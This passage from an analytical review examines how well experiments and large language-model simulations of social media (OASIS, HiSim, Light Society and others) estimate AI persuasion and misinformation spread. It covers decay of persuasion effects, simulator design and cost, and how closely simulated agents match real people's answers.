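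The weight that people give to an AI source can also change with what they hear about it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the party they opposed. A stronger version, which also suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had political ties, reduced persuasion by 28% (confidence interval 16% to 40%), and a lighter version reduced it by 23%. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. In the equations, a 28% reduction would lower the weight from 0.08 to about 0.058. The experiment measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show what the weight would be a month later.

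### From one conversation to a year

The simplest use of these results is to ask what happens when conversations continue. The following example makes six assumptions:

- Each conversation moves a person by 4 points, close to the larger of the two American effects.
- Everyone has one conversation every ten weeks, at different times from one another.
- One third of the effect remains after a month.
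- Every conversation is as effective as the first.
- Nobody hears opposing messages.
- People do not influence one another.

The experiments support the first and third assumptions, and the others are there to keep the arithmetic simple.

Even with all six, the answer depends on what happens after the first month. One possibility is exponential decay to zero, in which the effect keeps falling to a third of its size every month. It would be 1.3 points after one month, 0.4 after two and 0.15 after three. By the time of the next conversation, almost nothing is left to build on. The weekly decay rate is ln(3)/4.35 ≈ 0.253, and the average shift across the population levels off at

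4 / (0.253 × 10) ≈ 1.6 points.

It stays there for as long as the conversations continue, and disappears within a few months of their end.

The other possibility is that two thirds of the effect fades within the month and the remaining third is permanent. Each conversation then adds a lasting 1.33 points, and a person has 5.2 conversations in a year, so the permanent shift is

1.33 × 5.2 ≈ 6.9 points.

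After two years it would be almost 14. Both possibilities fit all the one-month follow-up measurements, but after a year the second gives a shift more than four times as large.

This gap is larger than the uncertainty about the one-month figure itself. If a quarter of the effect remained after a month, exponential decay would give 1.3 points and permanent accumulation 5.2. If 42% remained, the results would be 2.0 and 8.7. How often people have conversations matters too:

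| One conversation every | Exponential decay: long-run level | Permanent third: shift after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| Month | 3.6 | 16 |
| Week | 16 | 69 |

The last figure is impossible for someone who starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, so effects cannot simply add up at that rate. Under an averaging rule, each conversation moves the person a fixed share of the remaining distance to the source's position, so the shifts shrink as the person gets closer. With conversations every ten weeks, this correction only reduces the permanent shift in the first year from 6.9 to 6.6 points.

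The two forms of decay correspond to different opinion rules. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the average shift decays exponentially once a source stops sending messages, falling by the same factor, λ, at every step. With weekly steps and a λ of 0.8, about 38% of the shift remains after a month, similar to the British follow-up. Making a third of the shift permanent would require another rule, in which each conversation also moves the initial opinion to which people return. DeGroot's rule keeps the whole shift if everyone has moved equally, which is why it gave a shift of about 20 points after a year in the earlier table.

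A second follow-up at three months could distinguish exponential decay, which predicts an effect of 0.15 points by then, from a model in which a third of the effect is permanent, which predicts 1.33. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 7,000 people in each group at that follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if it adjusted for their initial attitudes. That is large for a persuasion study, but smaller than the experiments Hackenburg and colleagues have already run.

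### What a single conversation leaves out

People in these experiments had agreed to take part for payment. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants had to complete only two turns of conversation to earn their fee but continued for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversation engaging once it had begun. That doesn't show how many people would start one unpaid, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe people's willingness to do so as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion in practice. If 5% of a population had the conversation, an effect of 4 points would average 0.2 points across the whole population. The warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, so a loss of trust could reduce both the number of conversations and the effect of each.

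Whether exposure is voluntary also affects which opinion rule to use. In the British experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among people who had initially disagreed. Averaging rules predict this pattern because they move people in proportion to their distance from the source, and someone at 20 is four times as far from a source at 100 as someone at 80 is, whereas bounded confidence predicts the reverse. However, the researchers chose which position the AI would defend. Outside an experiment, people may avoid sources far from their own views, so bounded confidence could describe whom they choose to listen to even if it doesn't describe how they respond.

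A second conversation on the same issue might be less effective than the first because the person already knows the best arguments, or more effective because they have come to trust the chatbot. If each conversation were half as effective as the one before, their immediate effects would total at most 8 points, and the third that is permanent would be at most 2.7 points, however long the campaign lasted. The estimate of 6.9 points after one year assumes no such weakening.

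Opposing messages could cancel much of the effect, but equal effort on both sides does not guarantee it. If the two American chatbots had equal reach, each talked only to the other candidate's voters, and the electorate was evenly divided, Harris would gain 3.9 points among half of the voters and lose 1.51 among the other half. Her net gain would be about 1.2 points. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* also found larger effects towards the Democratic position than towards the Republican one. In its experiments, the Democratic position was always in favour of the policy, so the models may have been better at arguing for a change than against it.

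The same average can also come from very different individual responses. A mean shift of 4 points could come from everyone moving by 4 or from one person in ten moving by 40. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's unwarned group, 34% of participants gave up their misconception entirely or adopted the opposite view. Uniform and concentrated shifts lead to the same population average under DeGroot's rule with equal weights, but they can lead to different outcomes under bounded confidence, where a shift of 40 points can carry someone from one camp into another and a shift of 4 usually leaves them in the same camp. A modeller who enters only the average therefore assumes something about the distribution.

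Perhaps the largest gap is the effect on friends of the person persuaded. Suppose someone whose opinion has moved by 4 points has 20 friends, who each give that opinion a weight of 0.05. Each friend moves by 0.2 points, which adds up to 4 points across all 20, so the total effect is double what an experiment on the first person would record. To detect a change of 0.2 points among the friends, researchers would need roughly 245,000 people in each group, under the same assumptions about variation and power. Treating whole groups of friends at once would make the expected change larger and so easier to detect.

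Friends also make the measured decay harder to interpret. Suppose people follow DeGroot's rule, and each week give their own opinion a weight of 0.78 and their friends' opinions 0.22. If a study persuades only one member of a social circle, the others pull that person back, and about a third of the effect remains after a month. If an AI system moves the entire circle by 4 points, nobody pulls anyone back and the shift stays at 4. Study participants scattered across a country are in the first situation, while users of a very popular chatbot may be closer to the second. Part of the decay in the experiments could therefore come from treating so few people, in which case applying it to a whole population would underestimate the lasting effect.

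### Combining exposure with persuasion

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used some of these inputs to calculate whether a campaign could persuade large numbers of voters more cheaply with chatbots than with its usual methods. Following the political scientist John Zaller, they divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it.

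Chen and colleagues' two survey experiments measured acceptance. Hölbling and colleagues list 3,900 and 4,511 participants for the experiments, all recruited online, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the persuader. The experiments could not measure reception, because a survey supplies its own audience. Chen and colleagues used a simulation to estimate what it would take to reach voters outside the survey. This required assumptions about how a campaign would bring people into a conversation. Neither reception nor acceptance covers what persuaded voters pass on to their friends.

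A chatbot can have a larger effect per person than an advertisement but shift the electorate less because it reaches fewer voters. The 3.9-point effect in the American election experiment was roughly four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, according to Waldron. If an advertisement moved its viewers by 1 point and reached 60% of voters, while a chatbot moved its users by 4 points and reached 5%, the advertisement would shift the electorate by 0.6 points and the chatbot by 0.2. The chatbot would need to reach 15% of voters to match the advertisement.

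Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democratic societies, because campaigns could expand traditional persuasion much more easily than chatbot persuasion. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots. Both judgements depend mainly on reception, the step about which survey experiments provide the least evidence.

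## How large-language-model simulations of social media are built

Who sees a persuasive message on social media depends on who is online, whom they follow and what the platform's algorithm puts in their feeds. LLM simulations, agent-based models in which language-model agents stand in for people, can represent all three. One of the largest is OASIS, an open-source simulator of X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit that the research community CAMEL-AI released in 2024.

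### One time step in OASIS

OASIS divides time into steps, each of which stands for three minutes in its simulations of news spreading on X. In general, a step runs as follows:

1. The clock activates some of the agents. Each agent has a probability of being active in each hour of the day, which depends on how often the matching real account used to post at that hour. If the account posted twice and the busiest account in the group posted 20 times, the probability is 0.1.
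2. The recommender supplies posts. It has already ranked them, and the program draws a random sample from the top of the ranking.
3. The language model reads a prompt containing the agent's persona, its memory of earlier steps, the sampled posts and a list of possible actions.
4. The model replies with a reason and one or more actions, such as posting, reposting, commenting, following someone or doing nothing.
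5. The program records the actions in a database. A new post becomes available to the recommender and a new follow changes the network, so both can affect what other agents see later.

The original version had 21 actions, and CAMEL-AI's current documentation lists 23. Researchers can shorten the list, and in the simulations of how news spreads, agents could only like, repost, follow or do nothing. The standard prompt also tells the model that users mostly don't feel like reacting to a post, and that they should do nothing when they don't. This instruction probably has a large effect on every post's reproduction number, although it isn't based on any measurement of real users.

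The language model replaces only the update rule of a traditional agent-based model, and the other parts still strongly affect the results. When the OASIS team removed the recommender, most messages stopped spreading early, typically after one large account broadcast them. When they made every agent active at every step, the simulated spread no longer matched real data well.

### Two recommenders

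For X, OASIS scores each post separately for each user:

score = recency × popularity × similarity

Recency is ln((271.8 − age)/100), which is 1 for a new post and falls to 0 at an age of 171.8 time units. Popularity is the logarithm, to base 1,000, of the author's follower count plus one, with a minimum of 1. It is 1 for an account with 500 followers and 2 for one with a million. Similarity measures how closely the post's content matches the user's profile and recent posts. A new post with a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.6 if its author has 500 followers. A new post with a similarity of only 0.4 scores 0.8 if its author has a million followers, so it ranks higher.

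In its Reddit simulations, OASIS ranks posts by a "hot score", which combines a post's likes minus dislikes with its time of posting. The score is the same for every user. In the formula Reddit once published, a post needs ten times as many net votes to rank level with one submitted 12.5 hours later. Because the score uses a logarithm, going from one net vote to ten helps a post as much as going from ten to 100.

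Different influence campaigns work under the two recommenders. An operator on the simulated X benefits from matching messages to users' interests or recruiting an account with many followers, while a handful of fake accounts on the simulated Reddit can have a large effect by voting early. Real platforms use more complicated systems, and OASIS lacks the common technique of recommending what similar users have liked.

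### A million users from 196 accounts

Collecting data on a million real users would be impractical, so the OASIS team started from 196 real accounts with large followings and generated the rest. A program draws each new user's age, personality type and profession independently from published statistics, so a 16-year-old is as likely as a 50-year-old to be a doctor. A language model then turns these traits into a name, a short biography and a persona.

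Each generated user also receives two interests from a list of nine. There are 196 core accounts, and the user has a 0.1 probability of following each one that shares an interest with them. If the core accounts covered the nine topics evenly, a generated user would start by following about four of them, and each core account would have about 21,000 followers in a population of a million.

The generated users don't follow one another at first, so the network suits broadcasts from hubs but lacks the clusters of mutual friends that can provide reinforcement in complex contagion. Agents can add links during a run, but the starting network reflects the designers' assumptions. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) criticises large simulations in general for assuming follow links or specifying them by hand.

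### What a million agents cost

The OASIS team reported how long each step took on Nvidia A100s, processors widely used for AI. The last two columns follow from the team's figures.

| Agents | Processors | Hours per step | Processor-hours per step | Time for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 6 hours |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 3.75 days |
| 1,000,000 | 27 | 18 | 486 | 22.5 days |

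Simulating a hundred times as many agents took about 1,200 times as much processor time. If each step represents three minutes, 22.5 days of computing would simulate an hour and a half.

These simulations take too long to run repeatedly at full scale. To compare a feed with and without warning labels, a researcher might want 20 runs of each version. With a million agents, those 40 runs would take about two and a half years on the same processors. Calibrating a simulation, or checking how its result changes with each assumption, can require hundreds of runs. Computing has become cheaper since 2024, but OASIS used a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a more capable one would use up some of the saving.

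A single run of a simulation can be misleading because it doesn't show whether its result is typical. The OASIS team ran two small simulations ten times each. All ten runs gave similar results when the original post had no competition, but only six did when 33 other posts competed for attention.

### What OASIS found at scale

In the million-agent run, celebrity accounts posted four pairs of true and false stories. In one pair, the true story said Amazon was expanding drone deliveries, and the false one said the company planned to eliminate its delivery drivers within two years. The researchers manually set the probability of sharing at 0.1 for core users and 0.01 for everyone else. The false stories led to more posts than the true ones, as in Vosoughi and colleagues' Twitter data.

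The same probabilities applied to true and false stories, so they do not explain the difference. They do affect how far every story travelled, so the run cannot estimate the reach of a real rumour. The wording may account for some of the difference, since all four false stories ended with hashtags such as #EducationCrisis and none of the true ones did. One of the "true" stories reported record takings for a Marvel film, *Avengers: Forever*, that did not exist. Four pairs are also too few to separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of drama.

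The OASIS team also compared its agents directly with people. In 2013, Lev Muchnik and colleagues published an experiment in which online comments were randomly given one initial like, one initial dislike or neither. The OASIS team repeated it with 3,600 agents and real Reddit comments. Agents and humans gave similar scores to comments that started with a like. When a comment started with a dislike, the agents tended to dislike it too, while humans tended to correct the score by adding likes. A simulation with these agents would therefore probably exaggerate what an influence campaign could achieve by having fake accounts dislike its opponents' comments.

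Another experiment used false statements, such as that Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta. With 100 agents, the initial vote made no visible difference to how strongly later comments disagreed with a statement. With 10,000 agents, statements that had started with a dislike met more disagreement, and the team concluded that herd behaviour had grown with the size of the group. But the larger experiment also had more statements (21,919, up from 219) and more new comments per step (1,393, up from 14). The smaller experiment may have had too few comments to reveal the same effect.

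### Cheaper designs

Several teams have reduced the cost by querying the language model less often. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) used a framework called AgentTorch to simulate 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The team queried GPT-3.5 about each type of person, defined by characteristics such as age and income, instead of about each individual. If two out of three replies indicate that a type of person would go to work, everyone of that type has a two-thirds chance of working. The program draws each person's decision separately, so people of the same type can still act differently. About 400 queries were enough to simulate a weekly decision for the whole city.

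Asking the model once for each group of similar people works well when they face similar circumstances, as when New Yorkers received the same stimulus payments. It is harder to apply to social media, where two people of the same age and income can have completely different feeds. *SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of households moving around Chicago that asked the model once for each combination of household type and neighbourhood. Even so, a run of 15 steps took about 275,000 calls, and feeds vary far more than neighbourhoods do.

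*Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change* (Mou, Wei and Huang, 2024) introduced HiSim, which uses a language model only for the most influential and active users, called core users. Its main experiments had 300 core users, with personas taken from real Twitter accounts, and 700 ordinary users who followed an opinion rule such as bounded confidence. Software converts each core user's post into a number for its stance and intensity so that the rule can process it. Ordinary users never influence core users, so the design can't represent a movement that starts among ordinary users and wins over prominent accounts.

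Mou and colleagues compared the average attitudes in HiSim with those in real tweets about MeToo, abortion rights and Black Lives Matter. They chose the parameters on one period and tested them on a later one. Because running the language model hundreds of times was too expensive, they calibrated a version in which every agent followed the opinion rule. Adding the language-model agents improved the correlation with the real series for all five opinion rules in all three movements. With bounded confidence, the correlation for MeToo rose from 0.48 to 0.70. But in eight of the 15 comparisons, the average attitude ended up further from its real level. Mou and colleagues attribute such errors to the agents' tendency to take clearer positions than real users. HiSim therefore seems better at showing when opinion rises or falls than at estimating the size of the change, which is needed to estimate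 harm.

A simulation can also predict how whole groups react, without modeling individuals. In *GA-S³* (2025), each language-model agent represents a group of users. This saves computation, but a group average can be the same whether everyone shifts a little or a few members shift a lot.

The largest simulation, Light Society, has a billion agents and replaces most calls to a language model with a small neural network. To build it, Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, recorded how a language model responded in sample conversations and trained the network to predict those responses. This substitution adds its own error. When the researchers picked networks by their accuracy on individual replies, even the best of five types was off by 8.6 percentage points on one topic when predicting the share of conversations that changed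 someone's stance.

### How the systems compare

Simulators differ as much in their data as in their size:

| System | Agents | What reaches an agent | Source of personas | Comparison with real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S³ (2023) | 8,563 and 17,945 | Posts from followed accounts | Real users' posts and profiles | Spread and attitudes in two events |
| HiSim (2024) | 1,000, of which 300 use a language model | Recent posts, mainly from followed accounts | Real profiles and past tweets | Attitudes in three movements |
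| OASIS (2024) | Up to 1 million | Posts chosen by interest or hot score | Real accounts and generated users | 198 rumour cascades and a voting experiment |
| AgentSociety (2025) | Over 10,000 | Contacts and events in a virtual city | Partly real data | Aims to match real data |
| Light Society (2025) | 1 billion | Conversations with influencers | 10,000 World Values Survey profiles | Bargaining experiments, but no real opinion series |
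| SocioVerse2 households (2026) | 250,000, extended from 5,000 | Economic data and news | US household surveys | Official consumer confidence indices |

Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) built *S³* from real users and their follow links, but had to infer personal details from what people wrote. In a test, their method identified gender correctly 71% of the time, and its age estimates were off by 7.5 years on average. They also compared S³ with two simple rule-based models, independent cascade and linear threshold. S³ predicted how many people had heard the news more accurately than either model for a story about gender discrimination, but less accurately for one about nuclear wastewater.

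AgentSociety also simulates offline life. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes it as focusing on travel, employment and spending, which makes it better suited than a feed simulator to studying whether a message changes what people do. Rossetti, Stella and colleagues (2024) present *Y Social* as a digital twin, a virtual replica of a social media platform. However, replicating a platform's functions does not replicate its users, so the two need separate validation.

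Some of the newest work tests particular parts of a simulation more closely. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares the simulated effect of a change to the feed with the results of a field experiment with people, and *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) examines how strongly polarisation depends on the way researchers write the personas. Small simulations remain common. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026), for example, follows attitudes to immigration among 100 agents for 15 simulated days.

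### Whether more agents improve accuracy

Chopra and colleagues provide the clearest evidence in favour of scale. They allowed 300 language-model queries per step and compared how well three designs forecast the pandemic in New York. The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Design | People simulated | Unemployment error | Infection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query per type of person | 8.4 million | 25 | 95 |
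| Hand-written rules | 8.4 million | 41 | 2,915 |
| One query per individual | 300 | 57 | 4,312 |

Simulating the whole city with simple rules worked better than simulating a tiny sample with sophisticated agents. In a simulation of 300 people, each infection stands for 28,000 infected New Yorkers, so the model cannot represent the early stages of an outbreak. The same problem would affect a simulation of extremist recruitment or any other rare response to AI persuasion. The advantage of the language model over the rules is less certain, because GPT-3.5 may have learned about the pandemic from its training data, as Chopra and colleagues acknowledge.

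For common opinions, adding agents stops helping sooner. Zhang and colleagues simulated American consumer confidence by having a language model answer for 5,000 households and using a statistical method to extend the answers to a larger population. Increasing that population from 25,000 to 250,000 reduced the average error from 6.1 to 1.7 points, but doubling it to 500,000 made almost no difference. When Mou and colleagues added more ordinary users to HiSim, the match with real attitudes mostly became slightly worse. The OASIS team found that agents gave more varied and helpful advice in larger groups, but another language model judged the helpfulness, and nobody compared the advice with what people would say.

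Adding agents eventually stops improving accuracy because it averages out individual variation but not errors that all the agents share. If individual opinions vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the language model makes every agent 3 points too agreeable on average, the typical error in the population's average opinion is √(3² + 25²/N), where N is the number of agents. This error is 3.9 points with 100 agents, 3.01 with 10,000 and 3.00 with a million.

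Light Society's results are precise without being reliable. Five runs with a billion agents differed by less than 0.01%. But when Guan and colleagues switched conversations about short videos from French to Chinese, the share of conversations that changed someone's stance rose from 25% to 30%, and opinion across the whole population followed a visibly different path. They recommend treating the results as hypotheses to test, not as evidence about real societies.

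For most questions about AI influence, smaller simulations are probably a better use of the same computing time. By the OASIS team's figures, one run with a million agents takes as much processor time as about 1,200 runs with 10,000 agents each. Those runs could vary the prompt, the language model, the network and the sharing probabilities, and so reveal errors that come from these choices. A larger population would make the results more precise without correcting those errors.

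## Comparing simulated individuals with real people

The most direct way to find errors that all the agents in a simulation share is to put the same question to a simulated person and a real one, before either has heard from anyone else. Researchers can compare the answers on four targets:

- the average answer
- the spread of answers around the average
- the links between people's traits and their answers, such as how strongly trust in science predicts disbelief in a false claim
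- the change in people's answers after they read a message or take part in a conversation

A simulation can succeed on one target and fail on another. A modeller needs all four targets to estimate AI influence, because the change after a message gives the size of the initial effect, and the other three help determine who is close to adopting a belief and who passes it on.

### From voter profiles to two-hour interviews

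Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced "silicon samples", in which a language model answers a survey in place of its respondents. They gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of real participants in American election surveys, with details such as age, race, party and ideology, and had it complete a sentence about how each participant had voted. In the 2016 sample, Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote was 43.2% in GPT-3's answers and 47.7% among the real respondents.

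GPT-3 also named the candidate the person had actually chosen in 87% of cases. For strong partisans the figure was 97%, but anyone who knew their party could have guessed almost as well. For independents it was 62%, and only 53% in the 2020 survey, barely better than chance. The method therefore worked worst for voters without a firm loyalty, whom a campaign might most hope to win over. Argyle and colleagues claimed only that GPT-3 could reproduce the answers of groups, not of particular people.

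In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and predicted that person's responses to the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality test and other tasks. The participants completed the survey, test and tasks twice, two weeks apart.

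People do not always agree with themselves. Participants gave the same answer again to only 79.5% of the survey questions, so it would be unreasonable to expect a simulation to match all of their original answers. The researchers therefore divided the simulation's accuracy by the participants' own consistency. By this measure, the original agents, which used GPT-4o, scored 85%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*. A revision from November 2026, which used Claude Opus 5.5, makes it easier to judge what such a score means:

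| Source of the predicted answer | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, so the interviews add less than a score of 87% might suggest. Demographic details, which many simulations rely on, add almost nothing. Scores can also exceed 100%. Someone who would say yes to a question nine times out of ten repeats their earlier answer only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), whereas a simulation that always said yes would be right 90% of the time.

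The revised study also measured errors on all four targets. Three of its authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, but the results include clear failures:

| Target | Demographic details | Interview and survey | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average: typical error, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread: standard deviation relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
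| Links: correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Change: effect sizes relative to participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Richer information roughly halved each error, but it did not help in economic games with real money. There, the simulations predicted people's choices about as well as assuming that everyone would make the average choice.

### The average answer

The General Social Survey covers familiar subjects, and some of the simulations had access to each person's answers to similar questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test by running 19 new studies on both real people and simulated copies of them, with each copy built from the person's answers to more than 500 questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

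The copies' average answer typically differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that difference is about 9 points, as large as the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

Some of the errors had a consistent direction. The copies were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than the people they represented, and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A simulation of AI persuasion with such agents could therefore start with a public that is more comfortable with the technology than real people are.

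Language models do better at estimating how a whole group would answer. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measured error as the share of answers that would have to change for an estimate to match the real distribution. Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, had an error of about 3% on new questions. But simple estimates can also do well on this measure. On another set of questions, the study's own model had an error of 4.5%, while assuming that every group would answer like the country as a whole gave an error of 5.6%.

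### The spread of answers

The simulated copies gave answers that were too similar to one another, with a smaller standard deviation than real people's on 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes. Although its prompt included 500 of the person's answers, a copy typically answered more like a model with no personal information than like the person it simulated. This does not always happen. In Park and colleagues' revised study, simulations given both interview and survey data agreed more often with the person (73%) than with a model with no personal information (64%).

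The way simulators obtain answers may also make those answers less varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model correctly described a 70/30 split between two answers but gave the more common answer in all 200 separate calls. OASIS and similar systems call the model separately for each active agent, so a group of similar agents could all behave like the group's most typical member. A modeller could instead ask the model for the probability of each answer and have the program use those probabilities to draw each agent's answer at random. This would restore some variety, although the probabilities could still be wrong.

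A narrow spread can ruin a threshold model even when the average is exactly right. Suppose that ten people can see everything the others share, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must share a claim before they do. A researcher simulates the same ten people and obtains these thresholds:

| | Thresholds | Average | Standard deviation | People who share the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
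| Real people | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 10 |
| Simulated people | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0 |

Among the real people, the person with a threshold of 0 shares the claim without any encouragement. The person with a threshold of 1 shares it next, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have shared it. Among the simulated people, everyone waits for somebody else to go first, so nobody shares the claim. The spread of the simulated thresholds is 72% of the real one, close to the 70% that Park and colleagues measured for simulations based on demographic details.

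The researcher might now add one AI-controlled account that shares the claim. In the simulation, this account prompts the person with a threshold of 1 to share, and the cascade continues until all ten have shared. The researcher would conclude that a single fake account had caused ten people to spread a falsehood, even though all ten real people would have shared it without that account. In other populations, a narrow range of thresholds could have the opposite effect by leaving out the unusually stubborn people who would have stopped a cascade.

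### The links between traits and answers

A simulation can match the average and spread of real answers but assign those answers to the wrong people. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.20 between real people's answers and those of their simulated copies. The original agents built from interviews appeared to do much better, partly because the researchers calculated correlations across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. A model that predicts the same popular answers for everyone can score well across questions without capturing any differences between people.

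*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) examined the links that matter most for the spread of misinformation. It used three surveys in which people said whether they believed false claims and whether they would share them. The claims included that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals and that a single eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity.

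Each participant had also described their demographics, attitudes, media habits and the people they discussed such subjects with. They reported, for example, how many discussion partners they had and, in two of the surveys, how well those partners knew one another. Choi and colleagues gave this information to language models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and had them answer as the participant. They asked about belief and sharing in separate prompts, then averaged the answers across models.

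| | Public health | Climate change | Pandemic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 486 (US, 2023) | 377 (US, 2025) | 708 (South Korea, 2020) |
| Correlation between belief and sharing: people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation between belief and sharing: models | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief that the profile explains: people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Variation in belief that the profile explains: models | 83% | 76% | 74% |
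| Variation in sharing that the profile explains: people | 19% | 21% | 4% |
| Variation in sharing that the profile explains: models | 86% | 75% | 58% |

The models reproduced the broad distribution of answers, but their averaged answers correlated only weakly with those of individual participants, between 0.24 and 0.32 for belief and between 0.02 and 0.28 for sharing. In the public health survey, the correlation for belief was low partly because the data did not contain enough information to predict most people's beliefs. Even a regression fitted to the participants' own answers explained only 7% of the variation in belief, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.26. The language models, which had not seen those answers, reached 0.24.

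The more serious problem is that the models answered as if the profile contained enough information, and they relied on the wrong parts of it. When Choi and colleagues removed the information about discussion partners, their regressions became substantially worse at predicting the human answers but hardly any worse at predicting the simulated ones. Removing attitudes and media habits affected predictions of the simulated answers much more than predictions of the human ones.

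Choi and colleagues looked for the cause in 42,583 explanations the models gave for their answers. The explanations mentioned political leaning and trust in science most often, and personal networks relatively rarely. One model's public training data contained many passages that connected misinformation with trust in science, social media use or health literacy. Perhaps the models exaggerate these links because people have written so much about them. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive.

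Averaging the simulated answers probably exaggerates part of the contrast. It removes random variation, which makes the answers easier to predict from the profile, whereas each human answer came from one person on one occasion. But averaging would not make the models ignore personal networks, because it would reduce noise in the effects of both networks and attitudes.

These errors would distort a simulation of fact-checking. If belief and sharing are almost the same in simulated agents, a correction that reduces belief will reduce sharing nearly as much. Real people also share to entertain others or to show which side they are on. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. Choi and colleagues' own surveys did not test how agents respond to posts from friends, which requires a population of agents that interact.

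*Simulating Misinformation Vulnerabilities with Agent Personas* (Farr, Ng and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, that language-model agents playing characters are effective proxies for people. The researchers showed 2,132 headlines to GPT-4 and a small Llama model, which played eight characters such as a soldier, a retired professional and a believer in conspiracy theories. The agents' judgements about which headlines were real largely agreed with those of human annotators, especially when GPT-4 played an ordinary news reader.

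The two studies set different tasks. Farr and colleagues asked their characters whether headlines were real, a question with a correct answer that a language model may know. Six of the eight GPT-4 characters identified misinformation better than the human annotators, who were right about 63% of the time, and this makes a simulated public too hard to fool. The characters also rated how likely they were to share a headline, which has no correct answer. Their ratings clustered around the middle of the scale, while human ratings were more evenly distributed. The study compared the characters with annotators in general, not with soldiers or conspiracy believers, so it could not test whether the links between traits and answers were right.

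### The change after a message

None of these comparisons shows whether simulated people change their minds when real people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) studied this using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark any reply that changes their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight language models each played the poster and judged each reply separately.

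The models were wrong about 41–46% of the replies, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4o mini to 0.18 for GPT-5.5. Each poster had made their decision only once, so nobody knows how consistent the posters would have been. The models also had no information about the posters beyond the post. People who use this forum are probably more open to persuasion than most people.

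The models erred in opposite directions. The real posters had accepted half of the replies, while the published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% and GLM-4.7 about a third. When Gemini had to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, the acceptance rate fell to about 20%. A modeller who used these rates in a contagion model could quadruple a message's reproduction number by changing only the instructions to Gemini.

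The arguments that persuaded people also differed from those that persuaded the models. Replies that introduced new material were more likely to persuade the posters, while replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post were more likely to persuade the models. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of simulated ones, although just 1% of replies were purely emotional. A simulated campaign that selected its messages by testing them on language-model agents might choose ones that work poorly on people.

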